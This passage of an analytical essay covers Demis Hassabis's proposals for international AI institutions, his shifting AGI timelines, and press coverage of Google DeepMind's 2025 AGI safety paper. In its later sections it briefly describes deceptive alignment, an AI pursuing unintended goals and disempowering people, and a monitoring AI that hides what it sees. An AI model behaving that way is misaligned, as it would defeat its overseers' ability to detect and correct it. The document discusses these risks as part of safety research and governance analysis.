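In 1953, twelve European states signed the convention that set up CERN, and the laboratory was established in 1954. Member states fund it and run it through a council, where each state has two delegates and one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that this structure and the legal immunities of an intergovernmental organisation protect CERN from political pressure better than any national laboratory is protected. The convention also bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN has no authority over physicists who work elsewhere.

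European countries founded CERN together because particle accelerators cost more than any one of them could afford. No country had to give up a rival accelerator to join, and no company was selling the results. The leading AI companies, by contrast, can each afford to build their own systems and expect to make a great deal of money from them. A joint laboratory for the last steps to AGI would have to persuade them to stop building their own, or governments would have to force them, and CERN's history doesn't show how to do either.

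A laboratory that only did safety research would avoid this difficulty, but Chatham House describes others. It would depend on companies for access to their newest models and for information about how they built them, so it would often learn about problems late. It might also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they can see the risks up close. It would be badly placed to find risks that only appear when people use a system for a particular purpose. But it could produce things that companies have little incentive to pay for, including public tests that anyone could run on any model. It could also start work sooner than CERN's particle collider, which took more than a decade to build, because engineers can add chips and servers a few at a time.

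In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues for the more ambitious version, a single civilian project that would eventually become the world's leading developer of AI. He thinks the best security engineer and the best safety researcher currently help only one company each, which may not have the most powerful model. He also thinks companies at similar levels of ability can't slow down without falling behind, while a project far ahead of the rest could take its time when something looked wrong. He adds that, in fairness, whoever builds superhuman AI should answer to everyone, because everyone on Earth would bear the risk.

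His plan has four steps, though he expects them to overlap:

1. Build chips and data centres secure enough that nobody can steal a model from them.
2. Pool safety research, with companies attacking each other's models to find faults, and agree on how to scale up safely.
3. Combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI far beyond human ability.
4. Share the benefits around the world, partly by distributing weaker versions of the system.

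The most serious objection is that a CERN for AI could increase capability without increasing safety. Brundage largely accepts the premise. He expects progress to speed up at step 3, when the companies would combine their different discoveries, and he calls this the most dangerous step. He replies that the earlier steps come first, and that even a fairly reckless joint project might be safer than the present race. This defence depends on members' willingness to keep to the order. Governments that had spent billions on data centres and suspected a rival of running a secret project would be under pressure to reach step 3 early. The plan also gives up some of the openness that made CERN attractive, because members might have to keep some of their methods secret from one another so that a single leaker could not reveal everything.

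Brundage's answers to other objections are candid but incomplete. Asked whether the project would become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, he replies "It could be!" and suggests leaving to private companies whatever they do better. To avoid concentrating power, he would separate control of the technology from the place where people build it. The public could help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, and members could leave some decisions to randomly chosen people. He is least sure what to do about military uses.

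He also suggests that companies might rather join a joint project than face harsh regulation or nationalisation, and that countries might welcome it as a cheaper way to protect themselves against each other's military AI. But he concedes that trust between the United States and China is very low, and that nobody has yet produced a detailed plan.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory that would develop general-purpose AI people can trust. Its members would at first be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and it would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The proposal is unusually specific about how to run the laboratory, down to the article of EU law that would allow it. Petropoulos and colleagues thank a Google DeepMind policy researcher, among others, for his comments.

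The European laboratory would also add a competitor to the race without removing one. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to turn promising research into cutting-edge systems, partly because Europe has fallen behind economically. They answer that the laboratory's purpose is trustworthiness and that boards of independent experts would oversee it. But they also mention that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. On its own budget, the laboratory might do very good research on reliability, but it would struggle to get far enough ahead to give anyone time to be careful. Hassabis and the European planners both compare their projects to CERN, though the projects would have nearly opposite effects on the number of competitors.

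### Why cooperation is hard

Hassabis has become less hopeful about international cooperation. In February 2025 he attended an AI summit in Paris, where 58 countries, including China, signed a joint declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Critics had already complained that the declaration contained no enforceable commitments. Hassabis told Axios that rules on AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that this was getting harder: "Just look at climate." The interviewer found that he had no specific plan for cooperation beyond involving governments, companies, academics and civil society.

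The reasons Hassabis gave apply directly to his own proposals. If one country restricts its companies, others can carry on, and a system developed anywhere can spread everywhere. He has repeated both points since then. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes governments' waning appetite for significant regulation. At the South by Southwest festival in London that June, Hassabis said that international cooperation looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context" (Aletihad (2025)). The following April he told Fortune (2026) that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" would be very hard in the current political climate.

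He told Perrigo in 2025 that the question of international standards and cooperation, between companies as well as countries, kept him up at night. In the same interview he said he did not expect the world to act together quickly enough to do anything meaningful about climate change, and that new technology would have to solve it instead. That pessimism is awkward for someone who wants AI governed by the same kind of collective action. AI might help with climate change, but it can't make up for a failure to cooperate over AI unless people are prepared to trust the systems whose safety is in question.

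By July 2026 Hassabis was calling for something smaller, a watchdog led by the United States (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)), as a starting point for international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* raises doubt about whether China would follow an American body.

### What exists in late 2026

Governments have made the most progress on the IPCC model. After the 2023 summit in Britain, they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. As with the IPCC, independent experts summarise the evidence and leave policy to governments. Governments advise on the text but do not approve it line by line. This lets the writers work faster, but it also makes it easier for governments to ignore findings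 they dislike.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce assessments for a regular dialogue between governments. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing them, which weakens the panel's influence in the country where that influence matters most.

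The nearest thing to an inspectorate is an international network of government institutes that test AI models, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The network has no treaty and no inspectors, and China is not a member. No country or group of countries has yet opened a CERN for AI in either of Hassabis's senses. At the Indian summit in February 2026, he said that current institutions might not be strong enough for what was coming, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*.

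Google mainly contributes evidence to the two scientific panels, since both rely heavily on papers and test results that companies choose to publish. Its important contribution to the testing institutes is access to models. Google DeepMind is one of several companies that have promised to give selected researchers access to their models for safety work, but Chatham House questions how much such promises mean without legal backing. Google DeepMind also has an agreement with Britain's technology department that covers national AI security, public services and science (Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind chief urges smarter AI regulation*). The department includes the British testing institute, which has no legal right to demand a model from Google before its release.

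### What the proposals cost Google

Like Hassabis's other advice to governments and rivals, these proposals do not commit Google to anything. When Hassabis gave conditional support at Davos for a pause in AI development, the journalist Robert Wright called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects rival companies to agree to one soon (quoted in New Savanna). Google likewise loses nothing by supporting a joint laboratory until somebody builds one.

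This doesn't show that Hassabis is insincere. He has made roughly the same proposals since 2023 and volunteers reasons they may fail, which someone who wanted only good publicity would probably leave out. Someone also has to suggest an institution before governments can create it, and the head of a leading laboratory gets a hearing that a professor might not.

Google could do parts of this without waiting for a treaty. Ho and colleagues suggest that safety researchers at AI companies could hold joint appointments at an international project, which would gain their knowledge without taking them away from the models they study. Google could offer the same arrangement to existing testing institutes, along with a contractual right to test its strongest models before release. For the more ambitious laboratory, it could publish the conditions on which it would hand over its best model and provide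 the engineers and computing power to develop it further. At Davos, Hassabis described who would work in such a laboratory and how carefully they would proceed, but not what Google would contribute.

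## The claim that society is not ready for AGI

Hassabis doubts that governments will cooperate in time, and in 2025 he expressed a similar doubt about society in general. News sites shortened the remark, which helped make it one of his most quoted warnings.

### What he said in April 2025

Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away and added, "I'm not sure society's quite ready for that yet". He was explaining why international cooperation kept him up at night. He said people also needed to think about how to control such systems and who should have access to them.

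That short answer touches on all three kinds of readiness. Cooperation between countries is institutional, control is technical, and "society" covers everything else. NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) ran the words "AGI Is Coming, Society's Not Ready" in quotation marks, though Hassabis had only said that he was not sure. DailyAI used a similar headline for an article whose forecast came from a different interview. Neither headline mentioned cooperation between countries or his doubts about whether developers could control the technology.

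In the other interview, for the CBS current affairs programme *60 Minutes*, Hassabis gave the same forecast and said the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News. Designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and he thought AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He also said AI systems still lacked the ability to come up with a question or hypothesis that nobody had thought of before.

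The programme's introduction, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease*, describes AGI as an intellect as versatile as a human's "but with superhuman speed and knowledge". Hassabis's own definition requires only the human range of abilities, so some viewers probably thought his dates were for a more powerful machine than the one he was forecasting.

Two months earlier, he had warned Axios that even if developers got everything right, economists, philosophers and social scientists needed to spend more time on what people want the world to be like after AGI.

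### How the forecasts have moved

In May 2023 Hassabis expected "very capable, very general systems" within a few years, Fortune (2023) reported. Throughout 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, including at a London festival in June (PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*) and at a San Francisco event in December. At the December event he guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the Transformer or AlphaGo (Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*).

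Demis Hassabis's estimates of the time until AGI fell during 2026. In May he attributed this to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*). He gave a range of two to five years in an interview with Semafor, according to The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, and in a July essay he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". His shortest forecast, two to three years, comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) covered on 21 October. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in the profile, which Mint reprinted as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

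In September 2026, Legg told the *Financial Times* that he stood by his earlier forecast for minimal AGI, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | What he was forecasting | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "The next few years" | "Very capable, very general systems" | Mid to late 2020s | Fortune |
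| April 2025 | Hassabis | 5–10 years | AGI with all human cognitive abilities, including scientific originality | 2030–2035 | Perrigo |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | 5–10 years | AGI | Late 2030 to 2035 | Axios |
| Early 2026 | Hassabis | 3–5 years | AGI with the full cognitive range of the human brain | 2029–2031 | Mint |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | AGI | 2029–2030 | Axios |
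| Mid-2026 | Hassabis | 2–5 years | AGI | 2028–2031 | The AI Corner |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | "Only a few short years" | AGI with all the cognitive powers of the human brain | No date | Axios |
| September 2026 | Legg | 50% chance by 2028 | Minimal AGI | 2028 | 凤凰网科技 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | 2–3 years | AGI with the full cognitive range of the human brain | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Mint |

Hassabis's AGI timeline shortened less steadily than the table suggests. The *Journal* gives his estimate in early 2026 as three to five years, but in New Delhi that February he said perhaps five, and one newspaper's headline about the same summit put it at eight. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* calls the exact trajectory disputed for this reason.

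His definition of AGI has changed less than his dates for it, though the details of the test he uses to illustrate it vary. He asked Perrigo whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the 1900s. In Exame's account of the 2026 profile, the AI has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 using only knowledge available by 1901. Both versions require scientific originality, whereas OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in September 2026 that the age of AGI had begun, and Legg replied that it was unclear whether OpenAI's new model met even OpenAI's own standard.

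Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts are now hard to reconcile. Legg gives even odds that AI will pass his lower threshold by 2028, and Hassabis expects it to pass his much higher one at about the same time or within a year of it. Both can be right if AI moves from ordinary to exceptional ability very quickly. If that takes several years, either Hassabis's forecast is too early or Legg's is too cautious.

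### How much time is left

Between April 2025 and October 2026, the earliest date in Hassabis's range for AGI moved forward 18 months, from April 2030 to October 2028, and the latest moved forward five and a half years, from April 2035 to October 2029. So the main change is that he has almost stopped expecting the slow scenarios, in which governments and employers would have had a decade to adapt.

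On the forecast he gave in spring 2025, a student who started a five-year medical degree that September would qualify at about the earliest date for AGI, and perhaps five years before it arrived. His latest forecast puts AGI in her fourth or fifth year. The institutions he has proposed would also be too slow. On that forecast, a panel on AI that started today and worked at the IPCC's pace would publish its first full assessment after AGI had arrived.

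The forecasts could easily be wrong. Hassabis told Perrigo that his estimate was "like a probability distribution", but a range of two to three years doesn't show how likely he thinks other dates are. In an April 2026 interview, he listed several unsolved problems, including learning continuously from experience, memory and consistent reasoning, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. If any of them needs a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, nobody can predict when it will be solved.

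But uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is not much of a reason to wait. If a government prepares for 2035 and AGI arrives in 2028, its retraining schemes and testing laboratories will be half built. Preparing too early would only mean spending some money sooner than necessary.

### Who he says should act

Nobody can ask "society" as a whole to do something, but Hassabis has raised at least five separate problems and assigns them to different people.

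**Jobs.** Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had a plan for the political disruption that would follow large effects on employment. Hassabis replied that economists and other experts needed to do more serious work on it. He expected people to manage teams of AI agents that did the mundane tasks, and thought the new jobs would be better on the whole, as with earlier technologies. In May 2026 he complained to Axios that his economist friends were "still not taking this seriously enough". He has a point, but the companies that sell AI agents are well placed to help economists study the subject by telling them which tasks businesses are handing over to agents.

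**Distribution of gains.** Hassabis told Perrigo that when AGI can do most things, the question will be whether the world can share the gains fairly. He admitted that he hadn't spent much time on this, "although probably I increasingly should", and again hoped that top economists would. He argued that if AI helped make energy almost free, countries could desalinate seawater cheaply and end water shortages, and eventually people could mine asteroids. With fewer things to fight over, he said, there would be less conflict and less inequality.

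Perrigo objected that somebody would still own the asteroids, and that land would remain finite. Hassabis conceded that politics would have to deal with the remaining problems, including the desire for power. He said the infrastructure for mining space would take decades to build, so if AGI arrives in two or three years, many people could lose their wages long before abundance makes up for the loss. Perrigo added that citizens had won democracy partly because they could withhold their labour, which would give them little leverage if machines did the work. Hassabis said, "Maybe we have to evolve to something else that's better," but did not say what that would be.

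**Misuse.** He said the difficulty was giving good people access to powerful systems while keeping criminals and hostile states from using them, and called it a challenge for "a field and a society". He wanted international standards for how developers build and deploy these systems. He told Perrigo that Google had a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity because it was the best in the world at them. In December 2025 he warned that attacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI.

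Hassabis said that nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk of losing control of AI, since eminent scientists disagreed about it. He said researchers had to measure the risk and deal with it in advance. Only people who work on AI can do that, and many of those best placed to do it work for him at Google DeepMind.

If people no longer need to work, they may lose the sense of purpose that work gives them. Hassabis wants "some great new philosophers" to consider this.

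He mostly asks people outside the industry to act on jobs, distribution and meaning, but when he discusses misuse and control he says "we", which includes Google. This division is reasonable, since few people would want an AI company to decide how a country should share its wealth. But in the Perrigo interview he raised control alongside society's lack of readiness, and the headline version leaves out control, which is partly his own responsibility.

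### The warning at Google I/O

Hassabis closed Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, on 19 May 2026 after more than two hours of product announcements. He said, "We're at the foothills of the singularity" (Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer foresee what happens next. According to Every, a technology publication that sent someone to the event, he put AGI "just a few years" away.

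The line was deliberate. "We debated it back and forth," he told Albergotti a few hours later. He told Axios the following week that he had chosen terms that were "a little bit provocative" to get governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently.

He could be criticized for having just helped to launch the things he wanted people to prepare for, but he in effect presented the launch as part of the preparation. He told Axios that the coming year of AI agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He also called Mythos, a model from the rival company Anthropic whose power had caught businesses and governments off guard, "a good warning shot across the bow".

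This argument has some merit. People learn little about AI agents by reading about them, and a company is better off discovering that its agent pays fake invoices when the agent handles small sums than when it runs the whole accounts department. Every's writer also thought getting tools to people who would use them mattered far more than flashy releases.

A practice run normally has an organiser who decides beforehand what counts as failure, watches what goes wrong, and delays the launch if the results are bad. Hassabis did not tell Axios who would do this for AI agents. If each company watches only its own products and keeps the results to itself, very few of the millions of people taking part will learn from the rehearsal. In 2022 he had complained that the public were the guinea pigs in other people's experiments.

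He wanted safety work to go faster, welcomed a possible executive order that would require tests before a model's release, and was discussing safety measures with the heads of other leading laboratories, though he wouldn't give details. He also said that all those laboratories were "quite focused" on systems that speed up their own development, which would bring faster research and new risks. If they succeed, there will be even less time to prepare.

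He has openly given a commercial reason for releasing products. In February 2026 he said Google's search business faces a "classic innovator's dilemma" because AI threatens it whether or not Google builds the AI: "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" (Fortune (2026)). That explains why Google launched its agents in May, but it has no bearing on whether anyone was ready for them.

### Whose problem is it?

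Suppose the chairman of a chemical company announces that its new plant will open in two years and that the town has no fire brigade capable of handling an accident there. The town should be glad he told them, but it might also ask why he doesn't postpone the opening.

The claim that society is not ready for AGI makes the gap sound like society's failing, while saying that companies are building AGI before society is ready makes the same gap sound like the companies' decision. Readiness depends on both how fast people prepare and when AGI arrives, and Google has much more influence over when it arrives than a school or a trade union does.

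In *Days of Future Past*, written in October 2026 about Hassabis's July essay, kwnorton takes the objection further. The essayist worries that Hassabis treats economic and philosophical questions as ones to take up after engineers have made the technology secure. Developers already answer some of these questions when they choose which abilities to measure, what behaviour to reward in training, and who may challenge a test used to judge a system fit for use. If that is right, philosophers who wait for AGI before starting work will begin after developers have made many of the decisions.

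One reply is that a warning can be useful even if the person giving it has an interest in the matter. Hassabis knows more than almost anyone about what the next models can do, and a government that ignored him because he works for Google would lose good information. It should allow for his motives, though in 2025 TIME called his forecast "rather pessimistic" by industry standards. Altman expected AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029, a date that now falls within Hassabis's range.

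The other reply is one his defenders make about the race in general, that restraint by Google alone would achieve little. This may be true of when AGI arrives, but a company can do a lot to improve readiness without changing that date. It can tell economists how customers use its agents, or give outside testers more time. It can do either without its rivals' agreement, though both have some downsides.

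His comments on regulation in the *Journal* profile make the first reply harder to rely on. He said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", the Free Press Journal reports. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of the profile, reports his argument that regulating something people don't yet fully understand would almost certainly produce bad rules, and that the public is quite unprepared for what AGI will do to the economy and to people's lives. If AGI is two or three years away and lawmakers should hold off until they understand it, the companies will make most of the important decisions in the meantime.

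The two positions are easier to reconcile if he objects to detailed rules but not to compulsory testing, which he had welcomed in May and which would help officials understand the systems. The Free Press Journal reports that days earlier he had warned a summit in Dublin of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their safety standards.

In the same profile, Hassabis said he was "very much in the solutions business" and, as the *Journal* paraphrases him, that it is irresponsible to bring up problems without trying to solve them. His answers to Perrigo about jobs and inequality did not meet that standard. The DeepMind Institute's essay on eleven economic policies is a start, but it gives its authors' own views, and Google has not said which of the policies it would support or help pay for.

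## How the press reported the April 2025 paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for keeping AGI from causing severe harm. The paper came out on 2 April 2025, is 145 pages long and has 30 authors, including Legg, Dragan and Turner. It identifies four kinds of risk and concentrates on two of them, misuse and misalignment. The other two are mistakes, in which an AI system doesn't know that it is causing harm, and structural risks, which come from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault.

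Most people who heard about the paper learned of it from much shorter accounts. Axios interviewed Legg for *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), and he said that AGI "can and should be regulated". SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025) summarized the paper neutrally. Nolan (2025) wrote the most alarming account, Fortune's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, with a headline that also mentioned threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* gave the most technical detail.

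Two specialists also wrote about the paper. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's main rivals, covered it in issue 407 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it at length in *On Google's Safety Plan*, under his pen name, thezvi.

| Report | Headline | Opening claim | Outside comment on the paper | Says that the plan sets aside mistakes and structural risks? |
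|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Time to start preparing for AGI | Google wants a renewed focus on long-term safety | None (Bengio and Amodei comment on the Paris summit) | No |
| SiliconANGLE | Google outlines a safety framework | This is one of Google's clearest commitments on AGI safety | None | No |
| Nolan, Fortune | Paper "predicts" AGI by 2030 and warns of existential threats | Human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and destroy humanity | Anthony Aguirre, Heidy Khlaaf; Gary Marcus on current AI in general | No |
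| The Decoder | AGI "might outthink humans by 2030" | Google has published a comprehensive safety strategy | None | In a picture caption |
| Clark | DeepMind "sees AGI by 2030" | Every frontier company faces the problem of what happens if it succeeds | His own | No |
| Mowshowitz | On Google's Safety Plan | Google deserves credit for writing its plan down | His own | Yes, at length |

### "Predicts" and "plausible"

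The word "predicts" in Fortune's headline is wrong. Shah and colleagues write that they are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI systems will arrive, but "find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030". They don't give a probability.

An event can be plausible without being likely. Shah and colleagues review a 2022 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, with a median date of 2040. Someone who agreed with her could reasonably call 2030 plausible, but she did not predict that date. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Shah and colleagues also cite a study of 95 older predictions about AI, which found that the experts contradicted each other and did no better than amateurs.

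Because AGI might arrive by 2030, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" concentrates on safety measures that a developer could quickly add to its existing training methods, and leaves slower, more fundamental research to others. The paper plans for AGI by 2030 without predicting it, so a later arrival would not prove the paper wrong.

The year is also roughly as far ahead as the authors think they can see. Part of their case is that computing power, data and better algorithms could all keep growing at recent rates for another five years, a period they chose partly because they could not make informed estimates beyond it. The Decoder was the only one of the six to explain this. It described four possible bottlenecks, including electricity and the supply of chips, but credited the analysis to the paper's authors, who took it from a 2024 study by other researchers.

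Fortune's headline also used the phrase "human skills", which considerably understates the capability that Shah and colleagues discuss. Their paper concerns a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. SiliconANGLE defined AGI as a system that could do any intellectual task a human can, and in the next paragraph as one "smarter than humans".

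Google was partly responsible for the confusion. In its announcement of the paper, the company defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks and said it "could be here within the coming years" (Google, 2025). This set a lower bar and a more confident timescale than the paper did. Legg, the paper's best-known author, also gives even odds of his minimal AGI by 2028, as Nolan mentioned. "AGI by 2030" was a fair description of what he believed about the lower threshold, but he and his co-authors didn't put it in the paper.

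Nolan's and Clark's articles were both more careful than their headlines. Nolan writes in her opening sentence that AGI could "plausibly" arrive by 2030, and near the end she quotes the authors on their uncertainty. Clark's subheading describes the date as a possibility.

### Where "permanently destroy humanity" comes from

The phrase comes from the paper's introduction, where the authors explain what they mean by severe harm. They describe a scale rather than set an exact threshold. At one end are harms that happen regularly, such as a self-driving car crash, which they don't count as severe because ordinary cars are involved in fatal crashes all the time. At the other end are existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity". They think society, not Google DeepMind, should judge the cases in between. They then add that AGI could pose a risk of severe harm.

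So the phrase helps define a term. Nolan quoted the passage only from the far end of the scale onward, so her readers reached the words "these ends of the spectrum" without having read about the car. In her opening sentence, she also joined the phrase to the 2030 date, which the authors discuss separately. NewsX reported the story in similar terms but included the authors' view that companies should not decide what counts as severe.

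The headline still had some basis. The authors include existential risks in severe harm, and Legg had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction two years earlier. They are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers did not intend, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it.

They also estimate how likely each step towards it is. They think it very likely that models will learn to plan, and likely that training will reward some kind of wrong goal. They are least sure whether a model would turn this into an undesirable long-term goal, which they rate from "very unlikely to plausible". A journalist looking for the most frightening part of the paper could have quoted this passage, including the authors' doubts. Nolan was right that the authors do not say specifically how AGI might cause human extinction.

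### The sceptics' objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, told TechCrunch that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically" (quoted by Nolan). A Google spokesperson told Fortune that a strict definition was not central to the argument, because the same safety measures could apply to more than one definition.

This answers Khlaaf's objection well for the safety measures, because testers can find out whether a model can break out of a sealed computing environment without deciding whether it is an AGI. The objection is stronger against the forecast that dominated the headlines, because a date for AGI means very little without a definition. The paper's threshold of the top 1% of skilled adults helps, though "a wide range" of tasks leaves room for argument about which ones to include.

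Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, doubts that today's approach can produce AGI at all. Nolan cites his view that language models cannot match human intelligence across all domains, partly because people can learn from very few examples. Shah and colleagues expect the current approach to keep working, but they say that if it stalled, much of their research would become less relevant and the severe risks it addresses would also recede. They agree with Marcus in part. They postpone work on goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it learns during use, partly because they judged that the models of early 2025 learned new skills much less well than people.

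A third sceptical argument is that nobody has shown that AI can improve itself in a runaway loop. Shah and colleagues concede this too, and look at evidence on what economists call the returns to research. Suppose AI systems did all the research on AI software, with a fixed supply of chips. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of research effort eventually led to more than a doubling of the software's efficiency, and slow down if it led to less. The best data come from chess programs, where each doubling of effort produces about 0.83 doublings of efficiency, making the software about 1.8 times as efficient. That is not quite enough for progress to accelerate. But the margin of error is wide enough that the true ratio could be above 1, and the median estimate for several other kinds of software is above 1, though not by a statistically significant amount. Shah and colleagues say that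 the evidence is inconclusive and that developers should prepare for the possibility anyway.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, overstated this in the other direction. He called the paper an "admirable effort" but told Fortune that, as the authors indicated, AGI could arrive "at almost any time" and rapidly improve itself. The authors think rapid self-improvement is plausible, but they assume that AI will not leap in one step from chatbots to systems that can do all human work. Aguirre's main complaint, that companies are closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them, is harder to dismiss, since the authors call their plan "a roadmap rather than a solution".

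Other critics of AI companies worry that talk of AGI distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most publicly known misuse so far involves harms such as faked videos and scam calls. They say these risks are important but leave them out because developers can observe such harms and then respond, whereas a catastrophe might leave no second chance. That reasoning is sound for a single scam but works less well for scams in total, because they exclude any harm that happens regularly, and a million frauds a year could hurt a country badly even if none of them counted as severe.

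### Two specialist readers

Clark found little in the plan surprising, since the other leading laboratories were doing much the same, but he thought it strange for a company to publish it. He imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds of people and calling this a long-term research challenge, while customers who turned to Chrysler learned that it had the same problem. The comparison in effect also described Anthropic, which Clark co-founded. He commended Google DeepMind for its honesty and was perplexed that such warnings didn't attract more attention and that some people took them for an elaborate form of marketing.

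He compared the plan to the "Swiss cheese" approach to Covid, in which each layer has holes but the layers together block most infections. This only works if the holes are in different places. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if the same attacks get past both. Shah and colleagues recognise that an AI system monitoring another might itself be misaligned and decide not to report what it sees. Mowshowitz similarly asked why a monitor that had missed a problem during training should catch it afterwards.

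Mowshowitz praised the paper, saying he could not have written it in any sane amount of time. But he called its assumption that AI will not make large, sudden jumps "scary as all hell", and thought that OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already looked like jumps to outsiders.

This is partly a misunderstanding. Shah and colleagues assume only that abilities grow smoothly with the computing power and research put into them. If those inputs increased tenfold in a month, abilities could shoot up that month without contradicting the assumption. Mowshowitz's better argument is that even a smooth increase in ability can cause a sudden change in behaviour, because a strategy that was hopeless for years can start to work. He wanted Google to decide in advance who could raise the alarm if an experiment produced a huge jump, and what would happen next.

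He also doubted "amplified oversight", the idea that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves with help from other AI systems. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a person judges between them. Mowshowitz suggested that researchers could test the idea now by measuring how often people who cannot program judge difficult code correctly with an AI's help. If they do badly, there is little reason to expect experts to do better at supervising a superhuman system.

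### What most of the reports left out

None of the four news reports explained in its main text that the plan covers only two of the four risks, though The Decoder mentioned it in a diagram caption. Axios said that Google offered ways to reduce the risks in each category, including policy changes, but the authors leave structural risks and governance out of scope and do little more than list some precautions against mistakes. Clark did not mention the omissions either, while Mowshowitz approved of the authors' openness about them and noted that they had postponed work on superintelligence.

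This matters most for structural risks, which overlap with much of what Hassabis means when he says society may not be ready. SiliconANGLE gave economic disruption and imbalances of power as examples of these risks, so its readers could easily have assumed that Google had a plan for them. SiliconANGLE also called the paper a "commitment", which was too strong because the authors call it exploratory and a research agenda.

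Nolan misreported two other points. She wrote that the strategy focused on preventing misuse, but the paper has about 14 pages on misuse and 38 on misalignment. She also wrote that the authors accused OpenAI of focusing too much on alignment research. They instead disagree with OpenAI's emphasis on automating that research, as The Decoder correctly reported.

Axios came closest to comparing the paper with Google's conduct, noting that Pichai had said at the Paris summit two months earlier that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Google DeepMind (2025), in contrast, wrote in a launch post that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented".

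None of the six mentioned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released without a model card about a week before the paper. Shah and colleagues describe testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards where they find them. They write that early evidence suggests existing models don't meaningfully help people to cause severe harm, but the reports they cite for this are from 2024 and could not have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Axios had Legg available for an interview and could have asked him whether Google had run the same tests on the new model, and where the public could read the results.

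## What Google DeepMind's safety researchers say they do not know

Google DeepMind's safety researchers published their technical plan for AGI in spring 2025. Since then, they have published a good deal about how the work is going, including experiments whose results disappointed them.

### A clever tool loses to a simple one

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer works on the numbers from the layer before. Interpretability researchers try to tell from these numbers what the model is doing. If they could do this reliably, a developer could look for deception inside the model without relying on what it writes about itself.

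Many of them had put their hopes in the sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large stock of parts. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

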